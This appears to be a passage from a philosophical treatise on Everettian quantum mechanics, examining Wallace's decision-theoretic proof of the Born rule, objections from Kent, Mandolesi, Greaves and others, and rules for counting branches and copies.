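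Wallace admits that people violate the axiom in small ways. Someone may ask a friend to stop her ordering a third glass of wine, because she expects to want one. He observes that people don't generally think such cases rational, and that they describe them as conflicts, in which a person acts to stop her later self from getting what it wants. These cases also depend on a background of agreement, since she assumes that the friend will still be willing to help in an hour and that she herself will be glad of the help in the morning.

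If the momentary selves are the real agents, it is much less clear that they owe each other this agreement. *Prudence and Perdurance* addresses the resulting problem of explaining why one stage of a person should have any prudential concern for another. Wallace avoids this problem by taking the agent to be something that lasts long enough to act.

He makes an exception for copying. He says it may be callous, but is not irrational, to make a copy of oneself, send it to do something dangerous or disagreeable, and take steps to stop it from shirking. Someone who accepts a conflict of interest with their successors stops seeing themselves and their successors as the same person, and a person who is copied only once can do that.

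The axiom leaves some room for this attitude because it does not apply to successors about whom the agent does not care at all. In Wallace's theory, his other axioms imply that these can only be inhabitants of branches with zero weight. Copies have no weights, so someone who cared nothing for the worker could satisfy the axiom and still send her into any danger. Conflict can also arise when the agent cares about both copies. Suppose the cleaning lowers the worker's well-being by 10 units and spares the copy at home a loss of 15. If Anna counts them equally, she favours the plan by 5 units, but a selfish worker still objects to it.

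Whether Anna may lock the worker in with the spill is a moral question. *The Just Soul* (2014) considers a person whose day self and night self are separate objects of moral concern. It argues that the two selves may still coerce and restrain each other far more often than two ordinary people may, because they are physically, psychologically and narratively continuous. Anna is continuous with the worker, so she has some licence to coerce and restrain the worker. The copy at home has much less, because that copy shares a past with the worker but isn't continuous with the worker in that way.

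Wallace allows no exception for quantum branching. Because branching never stops, an agent can't treat each division as the arrival of strangers whose interests may conflict with hers. If such conflict were general, nobody would last long enough to act. He imagines a sceptic who replies that perhaps rationality makes no sense in a branching universe. He answers that at least one strategy, following the Born rule, satisfies all his axioms, so agency is possible there.

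That answers the sceptic, but Wallace has only argued that an agent can't survive *widespread* conflict with its successors, while the axiom forbids *any* conflict. He needs the stronger claim because his proof of the Born rule uses the axiom at several steps.

### Concerns that successors do not share

The physicist Finkelstein (2009) argues in *Has the Born rule been proven?* that people make decisions far less often than they branch, so an occasional violation need not destroy their agency. He also thinks people can reasonably have concerns that they know their later selves won't share.

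In his example, an agent will have two successors, each of which will have one successor of its own. The agent wants these two "grandchildren", who are in different branches, to fare as equally as possible. Neither immediate successor shares this concern, because each is the ancestor of only one grandchild. If one successor can win an extra dollar for its own line, it will, though a sufficiently egalitarian agent would rather it didn't.

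Finkelstein adds that even someone who follows the Born rule cares about the weights of the branches that will follow her choice, while her successors won't care about the weight of the branch they are in, which most people don't know. This is less damaging to Wallace than it sounds, because once a successor who follows the Born rule is in a branch, its weight relative to the other branches doesn't affect how she ranks her options there. A concern that successors don't share violates diachronic consistency only if it changes the ranking of something a successor can still choose. The egalitarian's concern does that, so she is a better example than the follower of the Born rule.

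In *One world versus many* (2009), the physicist Adrian Kent denies that there is a single rational way to care about several successors. He imagines a machine with a red button. Whenever someone presses it, the universe disappears and N others replace it, each with the same inhabitants and memories but a different number printed on the machine's tape. The inhabitants bet on the numbers. They know that every number will appear in some universe, so they see a bet as a way to move resources among their successors.

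One inhabitant may rank bets by the weighted average of her successors' utilities, as expected utility theory requires, while another may use the median. Kent directly criticizes a set of axioms from Greaves and Myrvold that rules out every strategy except the average, though he thinks Wallace's reasoning leads to the same result. He considers it "itself irrational dogma" to call the alternatives to the average irrational, since each strategy is well defined and has an intelligible motive.

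A small calculation shows how caring about the median conflicts with diachronic consistency. Anna's world is about to divide into two parts. One part will later divide into three branches and the other into two, and all five final branches have equal weight. In the part that will divide into three, her successor must choose between X and Y.

| | Her successor's three branches | The other two branches | Median of the three | Median of all five |
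|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 5, 5 | 10, 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Y | 4, 4, 10 | 10, 10 | 4 | 10 |

The successor prefers X when she considers the three branches ahead of her, while Anna prefers Y when she considers all five. Nobody can affect anyone in another branch, so the explanation that worked for the buttons does not apply here.

The successor could still agree with Anna by continuing to count all five branches, including the two she will never see. Similarly, the mother took account of the chance Benjamin had already had when she refused to toss again. Finkelstein's egalitarian could also have successors who still cared about equality between the two grandchildren. Wallace's framework excludes this by making a successor's preferences depend only on the state of her own branch. Someone who cares about the whole spread of outcomes has no obvious reason to accept this restriction on what people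 may care about. Diachronic consistency then seems a reasonable demand, but it supports Wallace's conclusion only when combined with the restriction.

Kent is too generous to some of his other strategies, however. He includes a "future self democrat", who chooses whatever her successors would vote for. Suppose she has three successors of equal weight, and three bets would pay them the following amounts:

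| | Successor 1 | Successor 2 | Successor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | $3 | $1 | $2 |
| Bet B | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| Bet C | $1 | $2 | $3 |

Two of the three successors would vote for A over B, two for B over C, and two for C over A, so the democrat's preferences are circular. If she pays a penny for each exchange, she can go from C to B to A and back to C, leaving all three successors poorer than if she had kept her original bet.

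Kent knows that the democrat violates Transitivity, and he cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which shows that plausible principles for combining a group's preferences can be inconsistent. That explains how the democrat comes to violate Transitivity, but it doesn't make it reasonable to keep doing so. Each successor only wants more money, and the procedure meant to serve them has cost every one of them threepence.

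### Whether selfish values are stable

A person who expects conflict between her copies might try to prevent it by changing what she wants. Dai examines this possibility in *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post that asks how selfishness could work in an agent able to revise its own way of deciding. He describes three designs:

- The agent's values depend on its own perceptions, so that each copy wants good experiences for itself.
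- The agent has fixed values about the world, and they include a detailed description of the individual whose welfare it seeks.
- The agent starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

An agent is *reflectively consistent* if it has no reason, by its own standards, to replace its way of deciding. Dai thinks only the agent with fixed values meets this condition. He tests the designs with counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin and, on tails, asks the agent for money. On heads, the predictor pays the agent a larger sum, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, it is better to be an agent that pays. After seeing tails, an agent refuses if its values depend on its perceptions or shrink with each observation, because it no longer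 cares about what happens on heads.

A comment under the post gives a copying example that needs no predictor. After a machine copies Anna, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other copy. The evening before, Anna expects to be both copies, so she wants the chooser to give up her unit. But in the morning the chooser is just as selfish as Anna was, and takes the 1 unit for herself. Anna therefore has a selfish reason in the evening to become a different kind of agent. The copies can't solve this by expecting to choose alike, because only one of them has a choice.

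The chooser has not simply abandoned Anna's values. Another commenter compares self-reference to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where to look among its own files. On a different computer, the same number leads to different data. Similarly, both copies inherit the instruction "look after me" unchanged from Anna, but it leads each of them to look after a different person.

This suggests a limited reform in which Anna could commit in the evening to caring about everyone who will continue her, while remaining as indifferent to strangers as before. Her copies would then share one aim, so the chooser would give up 1 unit to let the other have 2, and the worker would clean up the spill. The example counts against selfishness between copies, but it gives Anna no reason to care about her neighbours.

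Dai expects an agent whose concern shrinks with each observation to freeze its values when it notices the problem. He thinks reflection might lead a person to go further, decide that the earlier changes were mistakes, and rewind them. If she rewinds to the time before her first observation, she is no longer selfish at all. Or she might keep her inconsistent way of deciding because she doesn't want to become too alien to herself. Dai doesn't conclude which she should do.

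The copying example supports freezing more than rewinding. In the evening, Anna has a reason to reform because of what she wants then. Once the worker is awake, she has no such reason, because starting to care about the copy at home would be a loss by her present standards. She would have such a reason again only if a machine were about to copy her. Quantum branching is always about to happen, but it offers her no comparable gain, because people in different branches can't give up anything for one another.

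## A bet on a quantum measurement

Someone offers Anna a bet on the spin of a particle. She wins $100 if the result is up, which has weight 2/3, and loses $50 if it is down, which has weight 1/3. On the Everett interpretation both results will occur, so she is certain that some of her successors will be richer and others poorer. If she follows the Born rule, and an extra dollar is always worth the same to her, the bet is worth 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $50 = $50, and she accepts. But she might ask why the weights should affect her decision.

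The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that Anna must use the weights as probabilities to be rational. Wallace turned the argument into a rigorous proof, which he circulated in 2009, published in 2010 and revised in 2012. According to his theorem, anyone who knows the weights and satisfies a list of axioms will rank acts by their expected utility, with the weights as probabilities. This is a stronger claim than Savage made about ordinary agents, since his axioms don't settle which probabilities they should have. Under Wallace's axioms, Anna can value the prizes as she likes, but she must multiply those values by the weights.

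Greaves (2003) argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that calling choice pointless because everything happens anyway confuses the outcomes of a bet with the bets themselves. If Anna accepts the bet, both of its outcomes become real, but the situation in which she declined it does not.

### Ten axioms

Wallace treats preparing a particle, measuring it and paying out the winnings as one physical process, which he calls an act. He puts microscopic states in the same *macrostate* if they differ only in ways no agent could control, and he puts macrostates in the same *reward* if the agent values them equally. Being paid by blue cheque and by green cheque are different macrostates, but for most people they belong to the same reward.

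Four axioms describe the acts that Anna can consider:

- *Reward availability.* She can always choose an act that gives any reward she likes to all her successors. She can also arrange for successors in different branches to get different rewards.
- *Branching availability.* For any positive numbers that add up to 1, she can divide her branch into parts with those relative weights, without changing anybody's reward.
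- *Erasure.* If two states contain the same reward, there is an act available in each that would turn both into exactly the same state.
- *Problem continuity.* If an act is available, so is every act that differs from it by little enough.

The other six concern her preferences:

- *Ordering.* She can compare any two available acts, and her preferences are transitive.
- *Diachronic consistency.* If all her successors find one continuation at least as good as another, so does she, and if one of them also strictly prefers it, so does she.
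- *Macrostate indifference.* She does not care about microscopic differences within a macrostate.
- *Branching indifference.* She does not care whether a branch divides further if nobody's reward changes.
- *State supervenience.* Her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts would produce.
- *Solution continuity.* If she strictly prefers one act to another, small enough changes to either do not reverse the preference.

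Wallace defends diachronic consistency by arguing that agency would collapse without it. He defends branching indifference on the grounds that there is no definite number of branches, and the continuity axioms on the grounds that real agents have limited precision. Erasure and state supervenience are less familiar, and their purpose is easiest to see by following the proof.

### Equal weights

Anna can choose between two bets on the measurement of a particle whose two possible results, up and down, have equal weight, so each has an amplitude of √½. One bet pays $100 on up and nothing on down, and the other pays $100 on down and nothing on up. We want to show that she must be indifferent between them.

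After the measurement, the two bets leave the world in different states, because the paid successor has a record of "up" in one case and "down" in the other. But once a successor has her money, the result no longer matters to her. Suppose each successor then throws away the apparatus and keeps no record of the result.

| | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on up | √½ (up, paid) + √½ (down, unpaid) | √½ (blank, paid) + √½ (blank′, unpaid) |
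| Bet on down | √½ (up, unpaid) + √½ (down, paid) | √½ (blank, paid) + √½ (blank′, unpaid) |

The two entries on the right are the same physical state. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By erasure, there are acts that produce the states on the right.
2. By branching indifference, no successor minds whether she carries out the erasure, since it leaves her reward alone. (Despite its name, the axiom covers any act that keeps the agent within the same reward.)
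3. By diachronic consistency, Anna is therefore indifferent between each bet and the same bet followed by erasure.
4. By state supervenience, she is indifferent between the two bets followed by erasure, because they end in the same state.
5. By ordering, indifference carries over from one step to the next, so she is indifferent between the original bets.

If the amplitudes were √(2/3) and √(1/3), the argument would fail at step 4. The part of the final state in which the bettor is paid would have the larger amplitude after one bet and the smaller after the other, so the two final states would differ.

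This also shows why the same proof doesn't work for an ordinary coin. If only one result occurs and the coin lands heads, a bet on heads leaves Anna paid and a bet on tails leaves her unpaid. Destroying the records doesn't make those states the same. Wallace explains the point in terms of symmetry. People have always called the faces of a die equally probable because the die is symmetrical. But in a deterministic world with one outcome, something in the initial conditions must break the symmetry to make the die land one way, whereas nothing has to break it if every outcome occurs.

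Someone who insisted on assigning a probability of 9/10 to up here would prefer the bet on up. But if erasure follows, both bets end in the same state, so she would be ranking that state above itself. Wallace replies that she values the same thing differently under two descriptions, which state supervenience forbids.

### Two thirds against two of three

In one bet, the particle has a weight of 2/3 for up and 1/3 for down, and Anna wins $100 on up. In another, a different particle has three possible results, each with a weight of 1/3, and she wins $100 on two of them.

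Suppose the successor who wins the first bet then makes another measurement, with two equally weighted results and no money at stake. Branching availability ensures that she can. Her branch divides into two parts, each containing $100 and having a weight of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The world now has three parts of equal weight, two with the $100 and one without it, as it does after the second bet, and erasing the labels makes the two states identical.

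Branching indifference implies that the winner doesn't mind the extra measurement, so diachronic consistency implies that Anna doesn't mind it either. Together with state supervenience and ordering, this implies that she is indifferent between the two original bets. Someone who counts branches will object to branching indifference, because the extra measurement seems to turn one winner out of two into two winners out of three.

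Wallace's formal proof covers all other cases by dividing the branches of both acts until their weights match. For example, suppose one act gives $100 in two branches with weights 0.3 and 0.3, and another gives it in two branches with weights 0.4 and 0.2. Wallace divides each branch of the first act in the proportions of the second, 2 to 1, and each branch of the second act in the proportions of the first, 1 to 1. Both acts then give $100 in branches with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. This also works for irrational weights, so Wallace doesn't have to cut everything into equal pieces and approximate. Anna must therefore be indifferent between any two acts that assign the same total weight to each reward.

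### From weights to expected utility

The argument so far allows Anna to be indifferent between everything. To show that more weight on a better reward is better, Wallace first proves that Anna cannot disregard any branch with positive weight. Suppose she did not care what happened in a branch with weight 0.15. Then she would not care about a part of it with weight 0.1. By the previous result, only weight matters, so she would not care about any branch with weight 0.1. But she could divide her whole future into ten such branches, so she would care about nothing. This is impossible if she prefers at least one reward to another.

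Suppose one act pays $100 with weight 0.5, another pays $100 with weight 0.4, and both pay nothing otherwise. We can treat the two acts as agreeing everywhere except in a part of the future with weight 0.1, where the first pays and the second doesn't. The successor there prefers to be paid, and no other successor prefers the second act. Anna therefore strictly prefers the first act, by the second half of diachronic consistency.

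The remaining steps measure utilities as we did for the traveller choosing between Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam, but with weights instead of chances. Let $100 have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. If Anna is indifferent between a concert ticket for all her successors and $100 for successors with a total weight of 0.6 and nothing for the rest, the ticket has a utility of 0.6. The continuity axioms are meant to ensure that such a number captures her preference, by ruling out rewards that are infinitely better than others or better by an amount too small for any number to express.

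An act might give $100 with weight 0.2, the ticket with weight 0.5 and nothing with weight 0.3. Each successor with a ticket is indifferent between keeping it and exchanging it for a further branching that gives $100 on 0.6 of her weight. By diachronic consistency, Anna is indifferent to whether they all make the exchange. The act is therefore as good to her as $100 with a weight of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and 0.5 is its expected utility. We can convert every act with these rewards into this form and rank the acts by the weight on the $100, which is the Born rule used as a rule for choosing.

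The mathematics seems sound. Mandolesi (2017), in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, reorganises the proof and checks it line by line. He supplies some missing conditions and finds that macrostate indifference is unnecessary. He also adds an axiom that the agent strictly prefers at least one act to another. Without it, an agent who was indifferent to everything would satisfy the theorem trivially, whatever numbers we put in place of the weights.

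### Where Independence comes in

The theorem implies that Independence holds for branches, since anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies it, but the proof would be a poor argument for Independence if one of its premises already contained it. Mandolesi (2018), in the second part of *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argues that diachronic consistency does. Besides requiring Anna to agree with her successors, diachronic consistency requires her to apply the sure-thing principle to branches, judging a continuation branch by branch and ignoring every branch in which the options are equally good.

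His example uses three bets on particles with equally weighted results.

| | $1000 | Nothing | Loses $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | weight 1/2 | | weight 1/2 |
| Bet B | weight 1/2 | weight 1/2 | |
| Bet C: B, then A for those who won nothing | weight 3/4 | | weight 1/4 |

Suppose Anna would rather take A than do nothing. Her successors who win nothing in B would also rather take A, if they consider only their own branch. Diachronic consistency then requires her to prefer C to B, which she can do only if she thinks the extra branches with $1000 make up for the new branches with a loss. But suppose she wants at least some of her successors to have $1000, much as the copies wanted at least one of them to be immune. B already achieves that, and C only adds people who have lost money.

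Mandolesi argues that the physics gives the bettor no reason to think the extra winners enlarge anything, unless she already accepts that sets of branches have a size that matters. She can satisfy the axiom without knowing the Born rule, but she must believe in some such measure of branches.

A defender of Wallace could reply that a person can't practically keep track of what has happened in all the branches that have separated from hers, and that she would never decide whether to accept a bet if she first had to know how the others were doing. This is a fair objection to basing everyday choices on such concerns. But in Mandolesi's example there is very little to keep track of, because the successor who won nothing in B knows that others have won $1000. Like the successor in the median example, she can share Anna's concern for the whole set of branches, and if she does, she will decline A.

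The theorem therefore can't show someone who has a preference about the spread of outcomes that this preference is irrational. But if Anna judges each branch on its own and accepts the other axioms, the theorem leaves her no choice about how to weigh the branches against one another.

### Wiping out the record

Mandolesi's other main targets are erasure and state supervenience. Throwing away the apparatus isn't enough for erasure, because the final states have to be identical in every microscopic detail, including the air molecules that bounced off the pointer and the cells in Anna's brain. Yet Wallace also assumes that branches never merge again, usually justified by the fact that countless records of what happened remain in the surroundings and nobody can destroy them. Mandolesi therefore objects that Wallace needs these records to be permanent for this assumption, but needs them to be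 destroyed for erasure.

Wallace explains erasure briefly, arguing that an agent who discards the equipment has no fine control over which microscopic process she sets off, so if any erasure counts as available to her, all of them should. These will include two that take the different starting states to the same final state. Mandolesi replies that the starting states may differ in so many traces that no two processes the agent could set off would do this.

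The conflict doesn't make the axioms contradictory. Merging joins two parts of one actual state, whereas erasure compares the states that would follow two different bets, only one of which Anna will choose. Wallace also describes a small mathematical model that he says satisfies all the axioms. But it is hard to believe that the axioms describe people like Anna.

Perhaps that matters less than Mandolesi thinks. Decision theory often requires preferences between options that nobody will ever offer, and a perfect erasure seems only extremely difficult, whereas it was impossible for Benjamin to win a fair toss in every state, including those with no toss.

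But the harder erasure is, the less obvious it is that Anna is indifferent to it. She may not care whether the apparatus showed "up", and still object to having part of her memory wiped or to spending a year tracking down stray photons. Mandolesi finds an ambiguity in Wallace's use of "reward". If a reward is a prize such as cash, erasure doesn't change it, but Anna may care about other things. If it includes everything she cares about, then claiming that erasure doesn't change it already assumes that she doesn't mind the erasure. One can try to avoid this by imagining a quick and painless erasure, but the argument then depends heavily on that idealisation.

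According to state supervenience, Anna's preferences between acts depend only on the states they lead to. Wallace first defends this by supposing that she plays several games in quick succession and spends her winnings only at the end. The intermediate steps then make no difference to her. His better defence is that a process has no physically definite division into steps, just as the world has no definite number of branches, so she can't have preferences that depend on such a division.

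The same apparatus can measure a particle's spin or its position, depending on what the experimenter takes the mark on the screen to show. If Anna's odds for a mark changed with the name of the experiment, she would be preferring an act under one name to the same act under another. That seems to be a mistake, and the axiom of state supervenience is convincing as a rule against it.

State supervenience is less convincing as a ban on caring about the past. Mandolesi observes that gamblers may care how a bet proceeds as well as how it ends. A preference about the process can be expressed as a preference about the final state if that state contains traces of the process, in people's memories or elsewhere. This covers the mother who wanted a fair toss, as long as some evidence of the toss survives. But the proof applies state supervenience just after an erasure, when the relevant traces have gone.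 If she thinks it matters that Benjamin had his chance even when no trace of it remains, she rejects the axiom, and it is hard to say what mistake she has made.

### Uncertainty or concern

If we accept the theorem, we still have to explain what role the weights play in Anna's deliberation. On one reading, they measure her uncertainty. The philosopher Simon Saunders argued in 1998 that someone about to divide can't sensibly expect nothing, since having two successors is no worse than having one. She also can't expect both results together, since nobody will see both. He concluded that she should expect exactly one of them, without knowing which, even though she knows every fact about what will happen. According to Greaves, Wallace's early versions of the argument depended on this reading.

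Greaves thinks Anna would be mistaken to feel uncertain about which result she will see. Anna knows that she will have one successor who sees up and another who sees down, and both will be continuous with her. So she should expect with certainty to see up, and expect with certainty to see down, though not to see both at once. Greaves says that to be uncertain about something, we must believe there is a fact about it that we don't know. There is no fact about which result Anna's *only* successor will see, because she will have more than one. Asking which it will be is like asking for the exact position of an electron that has no exact position, so Anna should reject the question.

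Uncertainty does make sense briefly, after the measurement but before anyone looks at the dial, when each successor can wonder which result is in front of her. One could apply decision theory to these successors and argue that Anna should adopt in advance the strategy they will find reasonable. Greaves accepts that this argument works but thinks it doesn't identify the reason for the strategy.

She illustrates that reason with a choice about food. If Anna signs a form, her spin-up successor will have to eat olives, which she hates, and her spin-down successor will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither successor will get either food. Suppose chocolate is as much better than nothing as nothing is better than olives. Someone who follows the Born rule then signs if spin-down has more than half the weight. On Greaves's account, Anna signs because she cares more about the successor who will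 get the chocolate, and her reason has nothing to do with either successor's confusion before looking at the dial.

This is the *caring measure*. Anna considers several actual successors because she cares about them all, whereas in ordinary decision theory she would consider several possible successors because she doesn't know which will be real. The mathematics can be the same in both cases. Parfit's Relation R implies that each successor matters but not how much, since each remembers her equally well. Greaves therefore introduces a further relation, which stands for whatever matters in survival, and takes the theorem to mean that this relation holds in proportion to weight. She allows us to say that there is "more of" a high-weight successor if that helps, but not that a low-weight successor is less real.

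Physicists also use probability to test theories. On the Everett interpretation, every sequence of results occurs in some branch, so it is not clear how any sequence could be evidence for quantum mechanics. Greaves suggests that the caring measure can help. The standard rule for revising confidence in a theory is to set new confidence equal to old confidence given the result. Suppose Anna's concern for her successors sets the odds at which she bets before a measurement, and she then revises her confidence by some other rule. A bookmaker can devise a series of bets that she will accept one at a time but that will leave her poorer in every branch. She therefore has the same reason as an ordinary gambler to follow the standard rule. Greaves admits that the argument has no force against someone who treats the results as irrelevant and never revises her confidence.

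She was also unpersuaded that the proof could convince a doubter. The version she examined assumed *measurement neutrality*, the principle that a rational agent doesn't care how a device measures a quantity as long as it measures it. But one device may divide the world into two branches and another into many, and somebody who cares how many successors get each prize will not consider the two devices equivalent. Calling that person irrational for violating measurement neutrality would beg the question. In the 2009 proof, Wallace derives the principle from his other axioms instead of assuming it. This is an improvement, but it mostly moves the disagreement to branching indifference, which the same person will reject for the same reason.

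Greaves concludes that we should accept the Born rule as something close to a primitive principle of rational concern. Her reasons are that caring equally about every branch makes no sense, because there is no such thing as the number of branches, and that other systematic rules are very hard to construct. On this view, the theorem shows only that the principle fits together with the rest of decision theory.

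David Albert jokingly proposed a rival rule that does sound systematic, on which an agent multiplies each branch's weight by her own mass there, because there is more of her where she is fatter. Wallace objects that this rule violates diachronic consistency. Suppose two results have equal weight, Anna will weigh 60 kilograms after either, and a bet wins $10 on one and loses $11 on the other. By Albert's rule the bet is worth −50 cents, and she declines. But if she could make the winner weigh 90 kilograms, the winning branch would count for 90/150 of the total, and the bet would be worth 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $11 = $1.60. Anna would then want the winner to gain weight, but the winner herself would not want to. The objection doesn't apply to Adlam's five copies, because Wallace makes an exception for copies, so it could be reasonable for them to favour the heaviest.

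### Why a faint branch should count for less

Price asks why weight should guide concern. Suppose one of Anna's successors will be in agony in a branch with a weight of one in a thousand. She is fully real, and her pain is as intense as it would be in a branch with a weight of nearly one. If Anna would not sacrifice one child to give small benefits to the others, it isn't obvious why she should accept the same trade among her successors just because the one who suffers is in a low-weight branch.

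Wallace's theorem gives this successor some protection, since every branch with a positive weight must count for something. Anna may also regard agony as extremely bad and refuse most bets that would lead to it. But she must still mind the agony a thousand times less than she would if it happened on every branch.

Wallace replies by asking what justifies the corresponding rule about ordinary chance. Most philosophers accept what David Lewis called the Principal Principle, that if someone knows the chance of an event, her confidence that it will happen should equal that chance. Nobody has derived this principle from anything more basic. Chance, like weight, is a physical quantity in a theory, and one can ask of either why a small value should make Anna worry less. Wallace claims that the Everettian is better off, because there is at least a proof of the rule for weight. Greaves reports a similar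 argument from the philosopher David Papineau, that it would be a double standard to demand a justification for weight that nobody can give for chance.

Greaves also compares caring about branch weight with prudence. If a person is a series of stages linked by memory and character, it is unclear why the present stage should care about later ones. People who neglected their futures tended to die out, which explains why people care about theirs but doesn't justify it. Someone who didn't care about his future would not be moved by hearing that people like him die young. Likewise, people who ignored weight would tend to die out in high-weight branches, but this would not trouble anyone who really ignored weight. We don't usually conclude that prudence is baseless, and she sees no more reason to conclude that the Born rule is.

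This reply seems right about justification. To treat a small chance of something as a reason to expect that it won't happen is just to apply the Principal Principle, so "it probably won't happen" is not an independent reason to worry less about a small chance. But Price's question still has force that the parallel question about chance lacks. If Anna takes a one-in-a-thousand chance of agony and all goes well, there is no victim, whereas in the branching case there is always a victim, and Anna knew there would be. An unexplained rule for risking harm is easier to accept than an unexplained rule for discounting harm to someone who is certain to exist. The rule for branching is therefore less plausible than the rule for chance, though equally unproved, and a person who finds it repugnant has not misunderstood the rule for chance.

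### Whether the proof already needs probability

A more technical worry is that the proof is circular. It starts by assuming agents, measuring devices and envelopes of cash in well-behaved branches. Physicists use decoherence to obtain such branches from the quantum state, and they neglect parts of the state with tiny amplitudes. They can ordinarily justify this by saying that those parts represent very improbable events, but an Everettian isn't entitled to say so before proving the Born rule. Mandolesi credits this objection to David Baker, who made it in 2007. Greaves had already noted that interference may be common among branches of very low amplitude, and that an Everettian might need something like probability to justify ignoring them.

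Mandolesi describes how strange the world could look if we took tiny components as seriously as large ones. Almost every macroscopic history would occur, objects would jump about, and records would be unreliable. Anna could hardly assume that an act that pays her successors $100 does only that, because any real act also produces low-amplitude branches in which something else happens.

According to Mandolesi, Wallace answers that we can neglect these components without mentioning probability, because in a reasonable physical theory a small change in the state doesn't drastically change the structures that emerge from it. Physicists routinely approximate this way. Mandolesi objects that other approximations get a quantity slightly wrong, whereas this one leaves out entire worlds with people in them. He adds that if we may neglect low-weight branches from the start, we might as well use a simpler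 argument that Everett gave in 1957. Everett proved that the squared amplitude is the only measure on branches that further branching preserves, and that the total measure of branches with the wrong frequencies shrinks towards zero as experiments accumulate. His argument fell short only because it gave no reason to neglect branches with a small measure.

A related objection is that we can't defend any rule of rational choice before we have probabilities. We can recommend maximizing expected utility to an ordinary gambler partly because, over many bets, it tends to leave people better off. In a branching world, every strategy leaves some successors rich and others ruined. To say that the Born rule does well in *most* branches, we need a way to measure branches, and if we use their weight, we assume what we wanted to prove. A critic could also ask what goal the axioms of rational choice serve,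 as *Against Many Worlds* asks about constraints on self-locating beliefs.

Wallace considers a version of this from Meir Hemmo and Itamar Pitowsky, who object that someone who follows the Born rule knows that freak results will mislead some of her successors. He compares her situation to that of citizens whose government truthfully says it watches one in ten million of them, chosen at random. Each citizen would be right to think, "If they are watching me, they are probably lying," although everyone knows that five or six people in Britain will reason this way and be wrong. The comparison shows that a good rule can mislead somebody, but because branches can't be counted as citizens can, it doesn't show that the Born rule misleads only a few.

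The better Everettian answer is again that ordinary probability is no different. The law of large numbers implies only that a gambler's average winnings over many bets will *very probably* be close to the expected value, and a long run of bad luck is always possible. So a gambler who cites the law in support of expected utility has already decided to disregard very improbable outcomes. If she may do that, it is hard to see why Anna may not start by disregarding branches whose total weight is very small. This is close to Greaves's position. It suits Wallace less well, because he hoped to derive the rule from premises that a doubter would have to grant.

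The comparison is less helpful in answering Baker's charge. The gambler can establish that there are dice on the table before she asks how likely a six is. If an Everettian needs the Born rule to establish that there are dice, a table and a gambler, then a proof of the rule that assumes they exist is circular.

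## Counting copies and counting branches

If Anna accepts Wallace's axioms, she can't care about how many of her successors win a bet, only about their total weight. Many people think the number should matter instead, because each successor is a whole person who can't feel her own weight, so a prize for two of them seems better than a prize for one.

### A second measurement for the winner

Wallace considers someone who gives every branch equal weight. Suppose Anna does this, and she measures a particle with two possible results, receiving a reward of utility r if the result is up. One of the two branches has the reward, so the bet is worth r/2 to her. Now suppose that the successor with the reward makes another two-way measurement, with nothing at stake. Two of the three branches then have the reward, so the bet is worth 2r/3. The second measurement has raised the bet's value by a third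 without changing anyone's reward.

This shows that a branch-counter must violate either branching indifference or diachronic consistency, depending on how she counts. Price cites the philosopher Peter Lewis for a distinction between an Average Rule and a Sum Rule, which give different results here.

| | Value to Anna, one measurement | Value to Anna, winner measures again | Value to the winner, no second measurement | Value to the winner, second measurement |
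|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | r/2 | 2r/3 | r | r |
| Sum | r | 2r | r | 2r |

If Anna averages, she wants the winner to make the second measurement, but the winner doesn't mind either way, which violates diachronic consistency. If the measurement costs the winner a penny, she would rather not make it, while Anna still wants her to. Wallace found the same fault in Albert's joke rule, on which an agent cares more about branches where she is fatter. He imagines its followers hiring minders to impose diets on their successors. A branch-counter who averages would similarly need minders to make the winners keep measuring particles.

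If Anna adds up value across branches, she and the winner agree that it is better for more branches to have the reward. She violates only branching indifference, so the example won't persuade her unless she already accepts that axiom.

But the Sum Rule has a different problem. Suppose, very conservatively, that the number of branches doubles every minute. If Anna saves her chocolate for an hour, about a billion billion successors will eat it instead of one. After that hour, each of them will have the same reason to wait another hour. All her successors will agree with her about waiting, so nobody will ever eat the chocolate.

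In *The Everett Interpretation* (2021), Saunders describes a more careful rule that divides the probability equally at each branching. When the winner measures again, her half becomes two quarters, and the bet is still worth r/2. But a bet on a single measurement with three results, two of them rewarded, would be worth 2r/3. Anna therefore needs to know whether the world split once into three branches or twice into two. According to Wallace, there is no such fact in physics, because branching is continuous.

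Saunders also suggests that the rule may conflict with relativity. For example, two distant laboratories might each measure one particle of a pair whose state allows only three joint results: up–up, up–down and down–up, with the left-hand result first.

- If the left-hand measurement comes first, left-down gets 1/2. It doesn't divide again, so down–up has a probability of 1/2.
- If the right-hand measurement comes first, right-up gets 1/2. It then divides into up–up and down–up, so down–up has a probability of 1/4.

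According to relativity, if the measurements are far enough apart, there is no fact about which came first. So there would be no fact about the odds at which Anna should bet.

### Whether there is a number to care about

Wallace's second argument is that nobody could follow a rule of treating all branches equally, because branches have no definite number and nobody can control the branching. He compares such a rule to advising a trader always to buy shares that are going to rise. Even if treating all branches equally were desirable, he sees no objection to people settling for something else when they can't do it.

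Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, adds that Anna could learn something about the apparatus from a simple count, but nothing about the particle. Any real measurement produces huge numbers of branches for each result, which differ in details such as the positions of air molecules. Suppose an apparatus produces three million branches for up and two million for down. The ratio is 3 to 2 whether down has a weight of one half or one in a trillion. It jumps only if the weight of down is exactly zero, and nobody can align the equipment precisely enough to achieve that.

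Simple counting also conflicts with experience, as Mandolesi points out. Suppose for simplicity that each measurement makes just two branches, and that Anna measures ten particles, each with a weight of 0.9 for up. Of the 1,024 resulting branches, 252 contain five up results, and only 11 contain nine or ten. But those 11 have about 74% of the weight, and experimenters do usually find nine or ten. Counting branches would therefore imply that the people who confirmed quantum mechanics were in very unusual branches.

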